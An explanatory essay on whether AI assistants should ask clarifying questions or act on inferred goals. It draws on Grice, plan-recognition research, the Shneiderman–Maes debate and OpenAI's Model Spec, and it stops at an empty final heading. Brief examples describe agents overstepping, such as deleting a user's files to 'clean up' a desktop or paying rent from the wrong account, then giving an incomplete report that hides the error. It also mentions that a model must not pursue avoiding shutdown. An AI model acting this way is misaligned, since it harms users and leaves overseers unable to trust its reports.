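# When an AI assistant should ask a clarifying question and when it should act on what it infers

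## The choice an assistant faces when a request is unclear

People often ask for things without making clear what they want. Whoever receives such a request, whether a librarian, a shop assistant or a computer program, can take it literally, act on a guess about the goal behind it, or ask a clarifying question to find out what the person wants before answering or acting. Researchers who build dialogue systems have studied this choice since the 1970s, and it has arisen again with the language-model assistants that people now use for writing, searching and programming.

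Many of the field's examples are set in railway stations. Suppose a traveller at a Toronto station's information booth asks the clerk at 8:30 a.m., "When does the Montreal train leave?" Two trains go to Montreal that day, one at 8:50 a.m. from gate seven and one at 5:10 p.m. The clerk could reply in at least six ways, one of which applies to a day when the line is closed.

| Kind of response | What the clerk might say | What can go wrong |
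|---|---|---|
| Literal answer | "At 8:50." | The traveller does not know the gate and has twenty minutes to find it. |
| Overanswering | "At 8:50, from gate seven." | The traveller only wanted the hour, perhaps to tell a friend. |
| Clarifying question | "The morning train or the afternoon one?" | The traveller loses time and may think the answer obvious. |
| Stated assumption | "If you mean the next one, 8:50." | The traveller may not notice the "if". |
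| Several readings covered | "8:50 this morning, and 5:10 this afternoon." | The reply gets long when there are ten trains. |
| Correction | "No trains to Montreal today, but there is a bus at nine." | The clerk may be the one who is wrong. |

A literal answer responds only to what the words ask. But the clerk who says "At 8:50" is still guessing, because "the Montreal train" could mean either of two trains, and a traveller with a ticket for the afternoon one will leave with the wrong time. A clerk who states the assumption makes the same guess, but the traveller hears it and can object.

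Overanswering means giving more than the person asked for because the assistant infers a goal that seems to require it. Clerks often do this. *A Plan Recognition Model for Clarification Subdialogues* (Litman and Allen, 1984) analyses a real exchange from a Toronto station in which a passenger said only "The eight-fifty to Montreal?" and the clerk answered with the gate. The passenger had already given the departure time, so the gate was what they most likely still needed to know.

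A program can cover several interpretations of a request more easily than a clerk with a queue can. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) includes a prompt for a language model to list up to five interpretations of an unclear question and answer each one. The model should list interpretations separately only if they lead to meaningfully different answers.

### Why requests come out unclear

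Speakers leave out what they expect the hearer to supply. A traveller buying a train ticket does not say "today" or "from this station" because the clerk will assume both. This causes problems when the two people disagree about what is obvious. According to *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), people often leave out what seems obvious to them, while the assistant may see several reasonable interpretations. Skill does not remove this difficulty, since a clerk who can sell a ticket for any train still does not know which one the traveller wants.

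Other requests are incomplete because the person asking does not know enough to complete them. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a program that searches over many steps and writes a report with citations. They picked out the conversations in which a researcher reworded the first question after seeing an answer, and compared the first wording with the last. In 176 of 203 such pairs, the last version added information. Of those 176 first versions, 45% lacked a boundary, such as a time period, place or population, 37% lacked the precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as the criteria for a comparison. About a fifth lacked more than one of these.

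The sample is only three people, and the pairs come only from questions that were reworded, so they cannot show how often a first request is good enough. A researcher may also have learned some of the added detail from the first answer. Still, the figure for terminology is some evidence that clarifying questions have a limit, because a person who does not know the right term cannot supply it when asked. A traveller who has never heard of a "limited" train, for example, cannot say whether they want one.

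### What speakers expect of each other

Most incomplete requests succeed anyway, and the best-known explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he argued that conversation is normally cooperative and that speakers expect one another to follow a "cooperative principle" of contributing, at each stage, what the shared purpose of the conversation calls for. Under this principle he grouped more specific rules, which he called maxims, into four categories.

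- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- Quality: try to say what is true. Do not say what you believe to be false or what you lack evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, which includes being brief and orderly and avoiding ambiguity.

Grice thought the same expectations applied outside conversation. Someone who is mending a car and needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

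Because hearers assume that speakers follow the maxims, they can infer things the speaker never said. Grice called what a speaker conveys this way an implicature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* recounts one of his examples, in which a driver mentions being low on gas and someone replies that there is a gas station around the corner. The driver concludes that the station is open, because the reply would otherwise be irrelevant. Similarly, a traveller who hears the clerk's bare "8:50" will assume that the train is running and that there is still time to catch it, although the clerk said neither.

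But the clerk cannot tell from the maxims which of the six replies to give. How much information Quantity requires depends on the purpose of the exchange, and an unclear request leaves that purpose in doubt. Grice also had reservations about the half of Quantity that forbids saying too much. He wrote that excess information might only waste time, though it might also raise side issues or lead hearers to look for a point that is not there. He suspected that the maxim of relevance already covered these problems, and he admitted that he found questions about relevance "exceedingly difficult". The maxims can also conflict. A clerk who has not checked the departure board cannot be as informative as the traveller needs without asserting something on weak evidence.

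People also often phrase requests as statements or questions. A speech act is something a person does by saying (or otherwise communicating) something, such as requesting, promising or warning. The words alone do not determine which act it is. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, a passenger on a crowded subway who says "You're standing on my foot" literally states a fact but most likely wants the other person to move. An indirect speech act is one that a speaker performs by way of another. "Do you know the time?" has the form of a question about the hearer's knowledge but is nearly always a request for the time.

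The philosopher John Searle proposed an account of indirect requests, which the publisher John Benjamins summarises in its bibliography. In his account, the speaker performs two acts at once, the one they ultimately intend and the one they use to perform it. "Can you reach the salt?" can serve as a request because anyone making a request must assume that the hearer is able to comply, so a question about that ability suggests the request.

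Sometimes, though, the speaker does mean the literal question. *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (Perrault and Allen, 1980) gives the example of a parent leaving a child at the station who asks, "Do you know when the train leaves?" The parent wants a yes or a no, but a traveller who asks a clerk the same question usually wants the departure time. Allen and Perrault, who built a program that played a station clerk, discussed this difference in an earlier paper, *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts*. If the clerk cannot give the time, they wrote, "no" is enough to answer the literal question, but someone who was indirectly asking for the time should be given a reason.

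The same sentence can express several different goals. Blaylock (2001), in *Retroactive Recognition of Interleaved Plans for Natural Language Dialogue*, imagined a person asking a robot, "Do you have a watch?" If the person has just glanced at a bare wrist, the robot should give the time. If the person is arguing with a friend about what kind of watch robots wear, it should name the brand. If the room is burning and the person is collecting parts for an escape device, it should just say "Yes." Any of these replies would be rude or silly in the wrong situation. The surroundings reveal the goal in each case, but an assistant that receives only the typed sentence has much less evidence of what the person wants.

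### Ambiguous, underspecified and mistaken requests

A request can be unclear in two ways, which call for somewhat different handling. An ambiguous request has two or more readings. Someone who asks for "the Giants roster" may mean the football team or the baseball team, and the wrong roster is useless to them. An underspecified request has one reading but leaves out details the assistant needs to fulfil it. For example, a clerk who is told "Get me a ticket to Montreal" cannot sell the ticket without knowing the day.

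The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) shows how easily people confuse an ambiguous phrase with one that leaves out a detail. "I ordered filet mignon" does not specify whether the meat should come cooked or raw. A diner served raw meat in a restaurant will protest that this is not what they meant, but a customer at a butcher's shop will not. The phrase means the same thing in both places, and the setting fills in the missing detail.

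Many researchers use one word both for ambiguous requests, which have more than one meaning, and for requests that are underspecified in the narrower sense, which have one meaning but leave out a detail. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) defines a question as underspecified whenever nobody could settle its interpretation without further context. Two of its examples are also underspecified in the narrower sense, because "what's the capital?" lacks a country and a request for the "best" smartwatches lacks a standard. Its question about when the Giants last went to the playoffs is ambiguous. Its question about when the First World War broke out could be either, depending on whether the political and military outbreaks count as two meanings or as two details of one meaning.

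They then ran a classifier, itself a language model, over 3,824 questions from four standard tests of question answering. The share it marked as underspecified ranged from 15.9% to 53.4% across the tests. These shares are rough, because the classifier agreed with existing labels only 71% of the time on one set of questions and 77% on a smaller set that an expert had checked. Test questions also lack the surrounding conversation that would clarify many of them in ordinary life. GPT-4o answered the question in the paper's title with Leicester City and the answer key had Manchester City, but the question doesn't specify which championship, what counts as rich, or when.

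A mistaken request rests on something untrue, but it can still be clear. Suppose the traveller asks which gate the 9:15 to Montreal leaves from, and there is no 9:15. The question has a false presupposition, meaning it wrongly takes for granted that the train exists. If the clerk gave any gate number, they would confirm the error. The clerk has to point it out, and may then need to find out which train the traveller was thinking of.

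### Doubt about what the user wants and doubt about the facts

A station clerk may be unsure what a traveller wants or unsure about the trains. The clerk should ask the traveller whether they mean the morning or afternoon departure, but check the board to find out whether the 8:50 is running late. An assistant that cannot tell these two kinds of uncertainty apart will ask questions its user can't answer or search for information only the user has. Wen and colleagues write that programs that carry out long tasks still need a way to decide whether more searching will resolve an uncertainty or whether they need to ask the user.

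Uncertainty about what a question means is easy to confuse with uncertainty about its answer. One question that Huang and colleagues' classifier marked as underspecified asks who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a Hungarian composer born in 1811. The composer is Franz Liszt, and the classifier's stated reason was that historians dispute what his father died of. But it is clear what the asker wants to know, and the asker probably cannot help settle the historical dispute.

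Knowing the facts can also remove doubt about what the user means. The Toronto clerk could rule out that the passenger had come to meet the 8:50, because that train was leaving for Montreal, not arriving from it. Litman and Allen's model rules out as many readings as it can in this way. If several remain and it is the hearer's turn to speak, the hearer must start a clarifying exchange. If the speaker has not finished, the hearer may wait for more.

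### When the assistant can act

A language-model assistant is a program built on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Its developers have trained the model further to respond to requests. The simplest kind of assistant replies in words, as the clerk does. An agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as editing files or sending messages. The clerk would be in an agent's position if given the traveller's credit card and told to "sort out Montreal".

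The choice among the six replies then matters more. A traveller who is told the wrong hour can ask again, but one whose assistant buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day has lost money. An agent may also take dozens of steps based on one early guess, and the guess can be hard to spot in the finished work. Wen and colleagues removed details from test questions and gave both versions to three research agents. The reports on the incomplete questions met the original need substantially less well. Yet for the two agents whose citations they could check, the sources supported the claims about as well as in the reports on the complete questions, so a user who checked the references would have found little wrong.

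People have seriously defended five views of what the assistant should do. The first is that it should do only what the person asked, like a clerk who is asked for a departure time and gives only the time. The second is that it should work out the goal behind the request and serve that, like a clerk who also gives the gate. The third is that it should ask when it is in real doubt, as people routinely do with one another. The fourth is that it should act on the likeliest reading and state its assumption so that the user can correct it. The fifth is that it should ask only if the value of information, meaning the expected gain from learning the answer before deciding, outweighs the burden of asking.

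## The case for doing what was asked and no more

People who think an assistant should do only what it was asked still want it to answer "Do you know the time?" with the time, because that is what the person is asking for. They object to the assistant guessing why the person wants the time and acting on that guess.

Early programs that answered English questions about a database came close to this ideal. They turned the typed question into a formal query, ran it on the records and printed the result. An administrator who asked how many students had failed a course last term got the same number as a colleague who typed the same words, whatever either of them planned to do with it.

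Programs like this are easy to learn because a wording that works today will work the same way tomorrow. Their mistakes are also fairly easy to trace. If the number looks too low, the administrator can check the wording, the query or the records. If the program also guessed at the purpose of a request, it might infer that someone who asks about failures is reviewing the teaching, and leave out the students who never came to class. The number would look just as plausible, and the administrator would have no reason to suspect that the program had answered a different question.

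Even a program that follows instructions literally sometimes has to guess what the words mean, as a clerk does when he takes "the Montreal train" to mean the next one. Users have some chance of catching a wrong guess about their wording, since they chose the words and can reread them, but they can't catch a wrong guess about their purpose unless the program tells them what it guessed.

### Shneiderman and Maes on control

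Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, spent years arguing that people should be able to predict and control what their computers do. In 1997 he debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory at two conferences. Maes thought that people would have to hand more of their work to programs. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

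Shneiderman's alternative was direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which people point at things on a screen, act on them in small reversible steps and see the result at once. His FilmFinder program, for example, plotted 1,500 films by year and popularity. A user could drag a slider to remove long films, click to keep only dramas and zoom in on recent ones, and the titles appeared once fewer than 25 films were left. The program never had to work out what the user wanted, and someone with only a vague wish for a good recent film could narrow the choices without putting the wish into words.

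He also doubted that a program could anticipate what people notice for themselves. When his team plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by how many days they waited for a decision on their treatment, odd lines appeared, which the team first took for a bug. The lines turned out to come from drug raids in one county, after which officials had put everyone arrested on a treatment plan at the same time.

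Shneiderman's main concern was responsibility. He argued that people who understand a display and feel in control of it will take responsibility for the decisions they make with it. He complained that popular articles blamed the computer when a system failed, although the cause was always a programmer or an operator, and he thought that talk of "intelligent, autonomous agents" encouraged this. On his account, when a program acts on guesses about its user, it is harder to tell who is responsible for a bad result. He also thought that trust depended on predictability. In cockpits and nuclear control rooms, he said, operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off, and may lose its help in an emergency.

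Maes's "software agents" were programs that learned a user's habits and interests and took the initiative on the user's behalf. One of them, Letizia, watched which web pages a person read and looked ahead for others they might like. Maes argued that people would need such programs because they had too much to keep track of and the web was too large and disorderly to lay out on a screen. She said that even with a perfect interface for repairing her car's engine, she would want someone else to repair it. She was willing to give up control over the details if the job came out more or less right.

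Maes granted that it would be very hard to build agents that always did the right thing. She therefore chose tasks in which a mistake, such as suggesting an uninteresting web page, would do little harm. She thought users would trust an agent if they understood what it did and could take back control when they wanted. She agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents, but thought the same was true of any other software.

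One of her laboratory's programs, Kasbah, stayed close to its instructions. It let people create an agent to sell a second-hand CD for them. The seller might tell the agent to ask for $12, accept no less than $9 and hold the price until near the end of two months. The agent then haggled within those limits.

Maes also suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. Alan Wexelblat was photographing the debate with that camera, and almost all his pictures were unusable. The camera focused on whatever was in a narrow area at the centre of the frame, which in most of the shots was a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman took part of the blame for not explaining the camera. He thought Wexelblat might share it as the user, and the manufacturer too, for a design that gave too little feedback. The mistake did little harm, as Maes wanted of agents' mistakes, but nobody noticed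 it until the slides came back. Shneiderman was worried that responsibility for it was split among three parties.

Shneiderman and Maes disagreed less than the title of their debate suggests. Shneiderman accepted adaptive programs that work out of sight, such as one that decides where on a disk to store a file, as long as what the user sees stays predictable. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and wanted users to be able to bypass them. Neither cited an experiment that compared the two approaches, and Shneiderman urged researchers to study real users doing real tasks. He also took the disappearance of several commercial products for querying databases and spreadsheets in English as a sign that natural-language interaction had failed. That point looks weak now that people make such requests of language-model assistants every day, but his argument about responsibility does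 not depend on it.

### True answers that mislead

The literal view relies on the user being able to see when something has gone wrong. But a literal answer can be true and still leave the user believing something false, without any sign of trouble. In 1984 Joshi, Webber and Weischedel, in *Preventing False Inferences*, gave the example of a user who asks a university's database how many French students failed a certain course last term. The program answers "None". That is true if every French student passed, but it is also true if there were no French students. In the second case the user may wrongly conclude that French students do well in a difficult course. (Kaplan's CO-OP program, from the same period, would point out that it knew of no French students.)

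The user's question in that example contains a mistake. Joshi and colleagues were more interested in questions that contain no mistake but whose true answers mislead. To handle these, they proposed revising Grice's maxim of Quality, which tells speakers not to say what they believe to be false. Under the revision, speakers must also consider what a true statement might lead the hearer to conclude. If that conclusion would be false, they should add something to prevent it.

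Their simplest example concerns a man named Sam. Someone asks whether Sam is an associate professor. He is, but he does not have tenure, although most associate professors do. People tend to assume that a case is normal unless they hear otherwise, so someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird will assume that Tweety can fly. The person answering can therefore predict that a questioner who believes most associate professors have tenure would conclude from a bare "Yes" that Sam has it too. To prevent this, the answer should be "Yes, but he doesn't have tenure."

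An answer can also mislead by working at first and failing later. Joshi and colleagues described an email program that users could leave by pressing the return key, but only if they had read all the messages they had selected. Otherwise they had to type QUIT. Suppose a new user who has just finished reading asks how to get out. "Press return" is correct, but the user will probably take it for the general method and later find that it doesn't work. The better answer explains why the return key works now and adds that QUIT always works.

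Joshi and colleagues' longest example involves the questioner's goal. Near the end of term, a student asks an expert adviser, "Can I drop this course?" It is too late, so the literal answer is "No."

1. The student is in one state, doing badly in the course, and wants to reach another, in which they can do better in this course or a later one.
2. Dropping the course would have been a way to get from one state to the other.
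3. People expect an expert to tell them the best way to reach their goal. If the adviser says only "No", the student will conclude that there is no way.
4. The adviser knows of another way, so that conclusion is false.
5. The adviser should therefore say, "No, but you can take an incomplete and ask for more time to finish the work."

The right addition depends on which options exist.

| Would dropping the course achieve the goal? | Is there another way? | Reply |
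|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes, and it is the only way. |
| Yes | Yes, and it is better | Yes, but there is a better way. |
| No | Yes | No, but there is another way. |
| No | No | No, and nothing else will work either. |

Nobody can foresee every conclusion that a listener might draw, so Joshi and colleagues limited the duty. The answerer needs to prevent only false conclusions that contradict the facts it must consult to give a direct answer. For example, a program that counts the A grades in a course must look up the course anyway, so it can easily report that nobody taught the course that term. They admitted that they still had to define these facts more precisely. In Sam's case, the answerer mentions tenure only if tenure is already in mind, and they did not explain when it would be. They also invented their dialogues and reported no test of how often real users draw such conclusions.

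A defender of literal answers can accept the point about Sam without conceding much. "Yes, but he doesn't have tenure" still answers the question, and adding the second half requires no guess about why anyone asked. The student's case is harder to accept, because the adviser has to infer that the student wants a better result. Joshi and colleagues assumed that the system had already made this inference. The student might want to drop the course because of a new job, and then an offer of extra time would be irrelevant. But the offer takes only a few seconds of the student's time.

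### Goals an agent may pursue

Now suppose the adviser is an agent that can file the paperwork itself. If it infers the wrong goal and applies for the incomplete, the student has to get the application withdrawn.

The firmest current version of the literal view is in rules about such actions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, bars the assistant from pursuing on its own any goal that is not "directly stated or logically dictated by the instructions". For example, if a user is having difficulty with a peer, the assistant can suggest ways to approach the peer but must not message the peer itself. The *Model Spec* also rules out goals such as raising OpenAI's revenue, avoiding shutdown or enforcing the law. The same rule applies to OpenAI's own mission, so a model should not take actions aimed directly at benefiting humanity unless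 someone has told it to.

OpenAI's reasons resemble Shneiderman's. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company explained that default rules make a model's behaviour controllable and let people predict it without writing detailed instructions. If OpenAI instead trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be making moral judgments on a very broad scale.

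These rules do not require literal answers. In the 2025 document OpenAI also told the assistant to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. If a user pastes in some code and a list of failed tests and writes nothing else, the assistant should understand that the user probably wants a fix. The assistant can infer this much because an answer leaves the user to decide what to do with it. The user with the difficult peer can read the advice and ignore it, but if the assistant messages the peer, the user has to live with a decision they did not make. Likewise, a station clerk who guesses that a traveller is in a hurry may mention the express, but should not exchange the ticket without asking.

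OpenAI replaced the 2025 version of its Model Spec in October 2026. It wrote in the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that models must do more than interpret specific instructions as they take more consequential actions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. In a passage he quotes, OpenAI criticises purely literal instruction-following because it fails in cases that users did not anticipate. But OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because the model would be replacing the person's judgement with its own. For example, if a user might later regret sending an angry email, the model can point this out, but the user decides whether to send it.

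An agent limited to stated goals must still decide how to pursue them, because few instructions specify every step. A request to book a trip to London, for example, may leave the flight, the hotel and the budget open. An agent can also do harm while pursuing the goal the user stated. In an example from the 2025 document, a user asks the assistant to "clean up my desktop" and it deletes all the files. This does clean the desktop, but the user presumably wanted to keep the files.

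## The case for working out the user's goal and serving it

A shopper asks a store clerk, "Where are the steaks?", and the clerk replies, "How many do you want?" The clerk has skipped the literal question, worked out that the shopper wants steaks and decided to fetch them. Perrault and Allen used this exchange to describe helpfulness in general as inferring someone else's goal, adopting it and trying to achieve it. The clerk might do this even if the shopper had meant to fetch the steaks without help.

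OpenAI's rules against pursuing unstated goals forbid an agent to take on many goals in this way. People who defend serving the user's goal reply that speakers count on it. Israel and Sidner (1981) pointed out in *Recognizing Intended Meaning and Speakers' Plans* that a speaker may state a goal without telling the hearer what to do, and expect a response that meets it. A traveller who tells a clerk "I need to be in Montreal by noon" has not asked for anything, but will be annoyed if the clerk only nods.

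### From a question to a gate number

Allen and Perrault gave the classic statement of this view in their simulation of a station clerk. Their program treated talk as part of a plan, a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can do it, and effects, which hold afterwards. Passing the salt, for example, requires having it and results in someone else having it. Telling someone a fact is also an action, whose precondition is that the speaker knows the fact and whose effect is that the hearer knows it.

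The program started from an action it had observed, the customer's sentence, and looked for the goal behind it. Researchers call this plan recognition. It is the reverse of planning, which starts from a goal and looks for actions that would achieve it. Allen and Perrault went through the steps for the question "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?"

1. Taken literally, the customer wants to know whether the clerk knows the departure time.
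2. People who want to know whether something is true often want it to be true. So the customer may want the clerk to know the time.
3. The clerk must know the time in order to tell it. So the customer may want the clerk to tell it.
4. If the clerk tells it, the customer will know it. So the customer may want to know the departure time.

Each step is plausible but not certain. For example, someone who asks whether the train is late usually hopes that it isn't, and the program had a second version of the rule in step 2 for such cases.

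The program also reasoned from customers' likely goals, which its designers had supplied. In their examples, a customer at a station wanted either to board a departing train or to meet an arriving one. The program built up a plan for each goal and tried to connect it to the chain of guesses that began with the sentence. Here the boarding plan connects easily, because anyone who wants to board a train needs to know when it leaves.

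The program then looked for obstacles in the plan, meaning goals that the customer could not easily achieve without help. *Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence* (Perrault, Allen and Cohen, 1978) gives the example of a passenger who asks when the next train to Montreal leaves and hears "At 6:15 at Gate 7." The time answers the question, and the gate removes an obstacle the passenger had not mentioned, since they need to know the gate to board. If there is no train that day, the clerk says there won't be one until tomorrow.

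An answerer who looks for obstacles to the asker's goal may even leave the question unanswered. Perrault and colleagues imagined someone asking where the nearest service station is when the hearer knows it is closed. "Two blocks east" would be true but misleading, while "It's closed" is more useful and makes the directions unnecessary.

### How the program chose between plans

One sentence can start many chains of guesses, most of them implausible. Allen and Perrault's program therefore rated each partial plan and always worked next on the most promising. It lowered a plan's rating if the plan included an action whose preconditions were false or that the person was unable to do, or if it aimed at something that was already the case or that the person did not want. Each additional problem lowered the rating further.

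The last penalty explains why "Can you pass the salt?" is normally a request. The asker can see that the hearer is able to pass it, so a plan to find that out would achieve nothing.

If a sentence led to several incompatible guesses, the program divided the rating among them, so the more guesses there were, the less support each goal got. The program gave priority to plans that fitted an expected goal. Perrault and Allen illustrated the importance of expectations with an interviewer who tells a room full of job applicants that the aim is to find out how many of them can write a certain kind of sorting program, then asks each person in turn, "Can you write a sort/merge?" In another setting that might be a request to write one, but here the interviewer just wants a yes or a no.

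When Perrault and Allen's program could not tell which of several hints a speaker meant, it took the question literally. For example, someone who asks "Do you believe that the Rapido is late?" about a train might be hinting that it is late or that it isn't. Perrault and Allen reasoned that a speaker could not count on the hearer to pick the right hint out of several, and so probably did not intend one.

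If the doubt was about the customer's goal, the clerk asked. Perrault and colleagues gave this example:

- A passenger asks, "When is the Windsor train?"
- The clerk cannot tell whether the passenger wants to board a train to Windsor or meet one from Windsor, and the two plans call for different answers.
- The clerk stops trying to infer the plan and adopts a new goal, which is to find out which plan the passenger has. The passenger knows this, so the clerk can achieve the goal by asking.
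- The clerk asks, "The train to Windsor?", the passenger says yes, and the clerk answers "3:15."

So the model had a place for clarifying questions, but only once inference had failed to settle the matter.

### Why give more than the question asks for

The simplest argument for overanswering is that it saves a turn. A passenger who hears only "At 6:15" will probably have to ask about the gate next, and may not think to ask until they have left the booth and the clerk is serving someone else.

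A stronger argument is that people often don't know what to ask. Someone looking for petrol will not ask whether the service station is open if it hasn't occurred to them that it might be closed. An answerer who knows the goal can see the problem and mention it.

Even a yes-or-no question can call for more than a yes or a no. Suppose a user asks a program that watches a street through a camera, "Did the bus turn off?" If the program replies "Yes", the user will probably ask where it went. In *Over-answering yes-no questions*, Wahlster, Marburger and colleagues (1983) used a language interface to a vision system to study yes-or-no questions that a hearer must interpret as questions such as "which?" or "where?"

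The idea of an obstacle limits what the answerer should add to what the plan requires and the person lacks. Perrault and colleagues applied the same limit to a program called OSCAR, which planned its own requests. If OSCAR was outside a closed door, it could ask the person inside to open it. If the door needed a key and OSCAR believed that the person didn't know where the key was, it could add that the key was in the closet, but it had no reason to do so if it believed the person already knew.

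### The classical worries

To apply this limit, a program needs to know what the user knows. *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning* describes the usual rule, which it calls the "redundancy constraint", as a ban on telling people what they already know or could infer. But a program serving strangers can only guess what they know. Perrault and colleagues noted that someone who asks for the screwdriver can be told "In the drawer with the hammer" if they know where the hammer is. Otherwise they may need to hear that it is in the third drawer from the left. If the program overestimates the user's knowledge, it leaves out something they need, and if it underestimates it, the user has to read things they already know.

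Extra facts can also mislead because, as Grice noted, hearers may look for a point that is not there. Suppose a traveller asks when the Windsor train leaves and the clerk says, "3:15, and there's another at 5:40." The clerk may only want to be thorough, but the traveller may conclude that the 3:15 is full or running late.

More seriously, the program may infer a plan the user never had. Perrault and Allen assumed that everyone has the same beliefs about what each action requires and achieves. According to *A Model Of Plan Inference*, earlier models often failed because they assumed that the person asking and the person answering share these beliefs. *Inferring Domain Plans In Question-Answering* makes the same objection to programs that answer questions.

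For example, suppose a traveller asks when the Montreal train leaves, wrongly thinking that it stops in a village where a friend lives. The clerk knows that it doesn't stop there. If the clerk assumes that the traveller knows this too, the clerk won't consider that the traveller might be going to visit the friend. The clerk will conclude that the traveller is going to Montreal and give the time and the gate, and the traveller will get on the wrong train. Giving only the time would have been no better, but here the clerk tried to work out the traveller's plan and got it wrong.

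In 2001, two decades after Allen and Perrault's station clerk, Blaylock found that most plan-recognition systems still had no particular strategy for recovering from wrong inferences, which he considered inevitable. Most also couldn't handle the variety of ways people phrase things. Allen and Perrault had avoided much of this difficulty by choosing a station, where exchanges are short and customers want only a few things.

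### What changes with language models

A language model can infer a user's goal without anyone writing out the plans its users might have. If someone asks how long to boil eggs for tomorrow's picnic, a current assistant will assume that they want hard-boiled eggs. It can make this guess from an ordinary, badly spelled message, and it can use what the person said earlier in the conversation.

It is less clear how well models infer goals that ordinary knowledge does not suggest. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) tests this with planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or directing a team of rovers. In each puzzle, a simulated person had several goals, and the model had to list all of them. The researchers told the model only some of the goals, along with the steps the person expected it to take, which offered clues to the rest. The model also had to allow for some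 false beliefs the person had about the starting situation.

Qwen3.5-27B did best overall. In the rover puzzles it found 75% of the missing goals, and it gave the complete list with nothing extra in 52% of puzzles. Gemma-4-26B found only 30% of the missing goals in the satellite puzzles, and its list was exactly right in 4% of them. Scoring models on the proportion of all goals they named could overstate their ability. If a person had four goals and the model knew two from the start, it could score 50% by repeating those two.

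The models were fairly small, and the researchers chose at random which goals to hide. The random choice removed most of what makes the picnic guess easy, since people who boil eggs for picnics nearly always want the same thing. The results suggest that a model may be much worse at inferring a goal when the user wants something unusual, but they don't show how often assistants misread everyday requests.

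### Using a draft to find out what the user wants

Allen and Perrault's clerk had to understand the customer before answering. A language-model assistant can often produce a complete attempt in seconds, and the user can discard it. This gives people who favor serving the user's goal a new argument for acting on a best guess, since the user's reaction to the result will show what they wanted.

People often find it easier to judge something in front of them than to describe what they want in advance. If an assistant asks someone who needs a wedding speech what tone it should have, they may not be able to say, but when they read a draft they can tell that it is too solemn.

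Wen and colleagues followed three researchers who expanded their questions after seeing an answer. The first report may have served the same purpose as a clarifying question, although the study did not test whether asking would have worked better. Shneiderman's FilmFinder relied on a similar idea, but he distrusted programs that guess.

But a draft that takes the assistant little effort can still take the user a long time to check. A user can see in a few seconds that a short email has the wrong tone, but might spend half an hour on a long report before noticing that it covers the wrong country. Answering a question about the country would have taken much less time. The argument also applies only to work that the user can discard, which excludes actions such as buying a non-refundable ticket.

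### Advice to keep going

OpenAI's 2025 *GPT-5 prompting guide* offers a strong version of the act-first approach for developers who want their agents to have more autonomy and ask fewer clarifying questions. Its sample instruction tells the model never to "stop or hand back to the user" when it is uncertain, but to research or deduce the most reasonable approach and continue.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 for coding cheatsheet* similarly instructs the agent not to ask people to confirm its assumptions, "as you can always adjust later". The agent should instead choose the most reasonable assumption, proceed, and document the choice for the user once it has finished.

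These were options for developers, and OpenAI did not recommend unlimited persistence. In the coding sheet, it also advised developers to specify when the agent should check in with the user. The Decoder's *Prompting GPT-5 for agentic workflows and advanced coding applications* reported that the guide recommended setting clear stopping points and distinguishing safe actions from risky ones.

OpenAI's reason is a good one for much programming work, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of the code, but it doesn't hold for an email that the agent has already sent. OpenAI's later *Prompt guidance*, which covers GPT-6.2, makes this limit explicit. It recommends reasonable, reversible assumptions for work within scope, meaning the actions and objects that the user has authorised. Between the earlier advice and *Prompt guidance*, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* offered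 a sample instruction to prefer progress over stopping for clarification when the request is "already clear enough to attempt".

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 guidance also discourages the model from describing what it could do, or offering to do it, and then stopping. This matters most when the user is not watching. Someone who gives an agent a two-hour job and goes to lunch will be annoyed to come back and find that it stopped after a minute to ask whether it should begin.

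Asking causes a delay only if the agent stops to wait for the answer. OpenAI describes a tool that lets GPT-6.2 send the user a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. An agent planning a trip could ask about the hotel budget and compare trains in the meantime. But if all the remaining work depends on the answer, the agent still has to wait or guess.

### Guesses that a finished result hides

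The case for acting first depends on the user noticing when the assistant has guessed wrong. A user who gets a solemn wedding speech will notice the tone. But a wrong number can look as plausible as the right one, like the count of failed students that left out those who never came to class. An assistant writing a long report or program may also make dozens of guesses, while the station clerk made only one or two in a short reply.

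In an example from Sikes and Sreedharan, a bank customer asks a chatbot to pay the rent. The customer expects it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month, but it pays immediately from the checking account, causing overdraft fees. If the chatbot then truthfully reported only that it had paid the rent, the customer would have no reason to suspect a problem until the fees appeared.

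In their experiment, models also listed goals that the simulated person did not have. With the more successful of two prompts, Qwen did this in an average of 11% of its answers and Gemma in 17%. A third model, Mistral-Small-24B, did it in 82% of its answers to the block-stacking puzzles and added about four goals each time. The researchers could count these additions because they knew the person's real goals. A user would have to compare each item on the model's list with what they wanted, and a user who asked for a finished product would have no list to check. Wen and colleagues' test of incomplete questions suggests that checking the references may not reveal the model's guess either.

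Better models will guess wrong less often, but people tend to stop checking an assistant that is nearly always right, so they may take longer to notice when it has misunderstood them.

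## The case for asking, and how people ask in conversation

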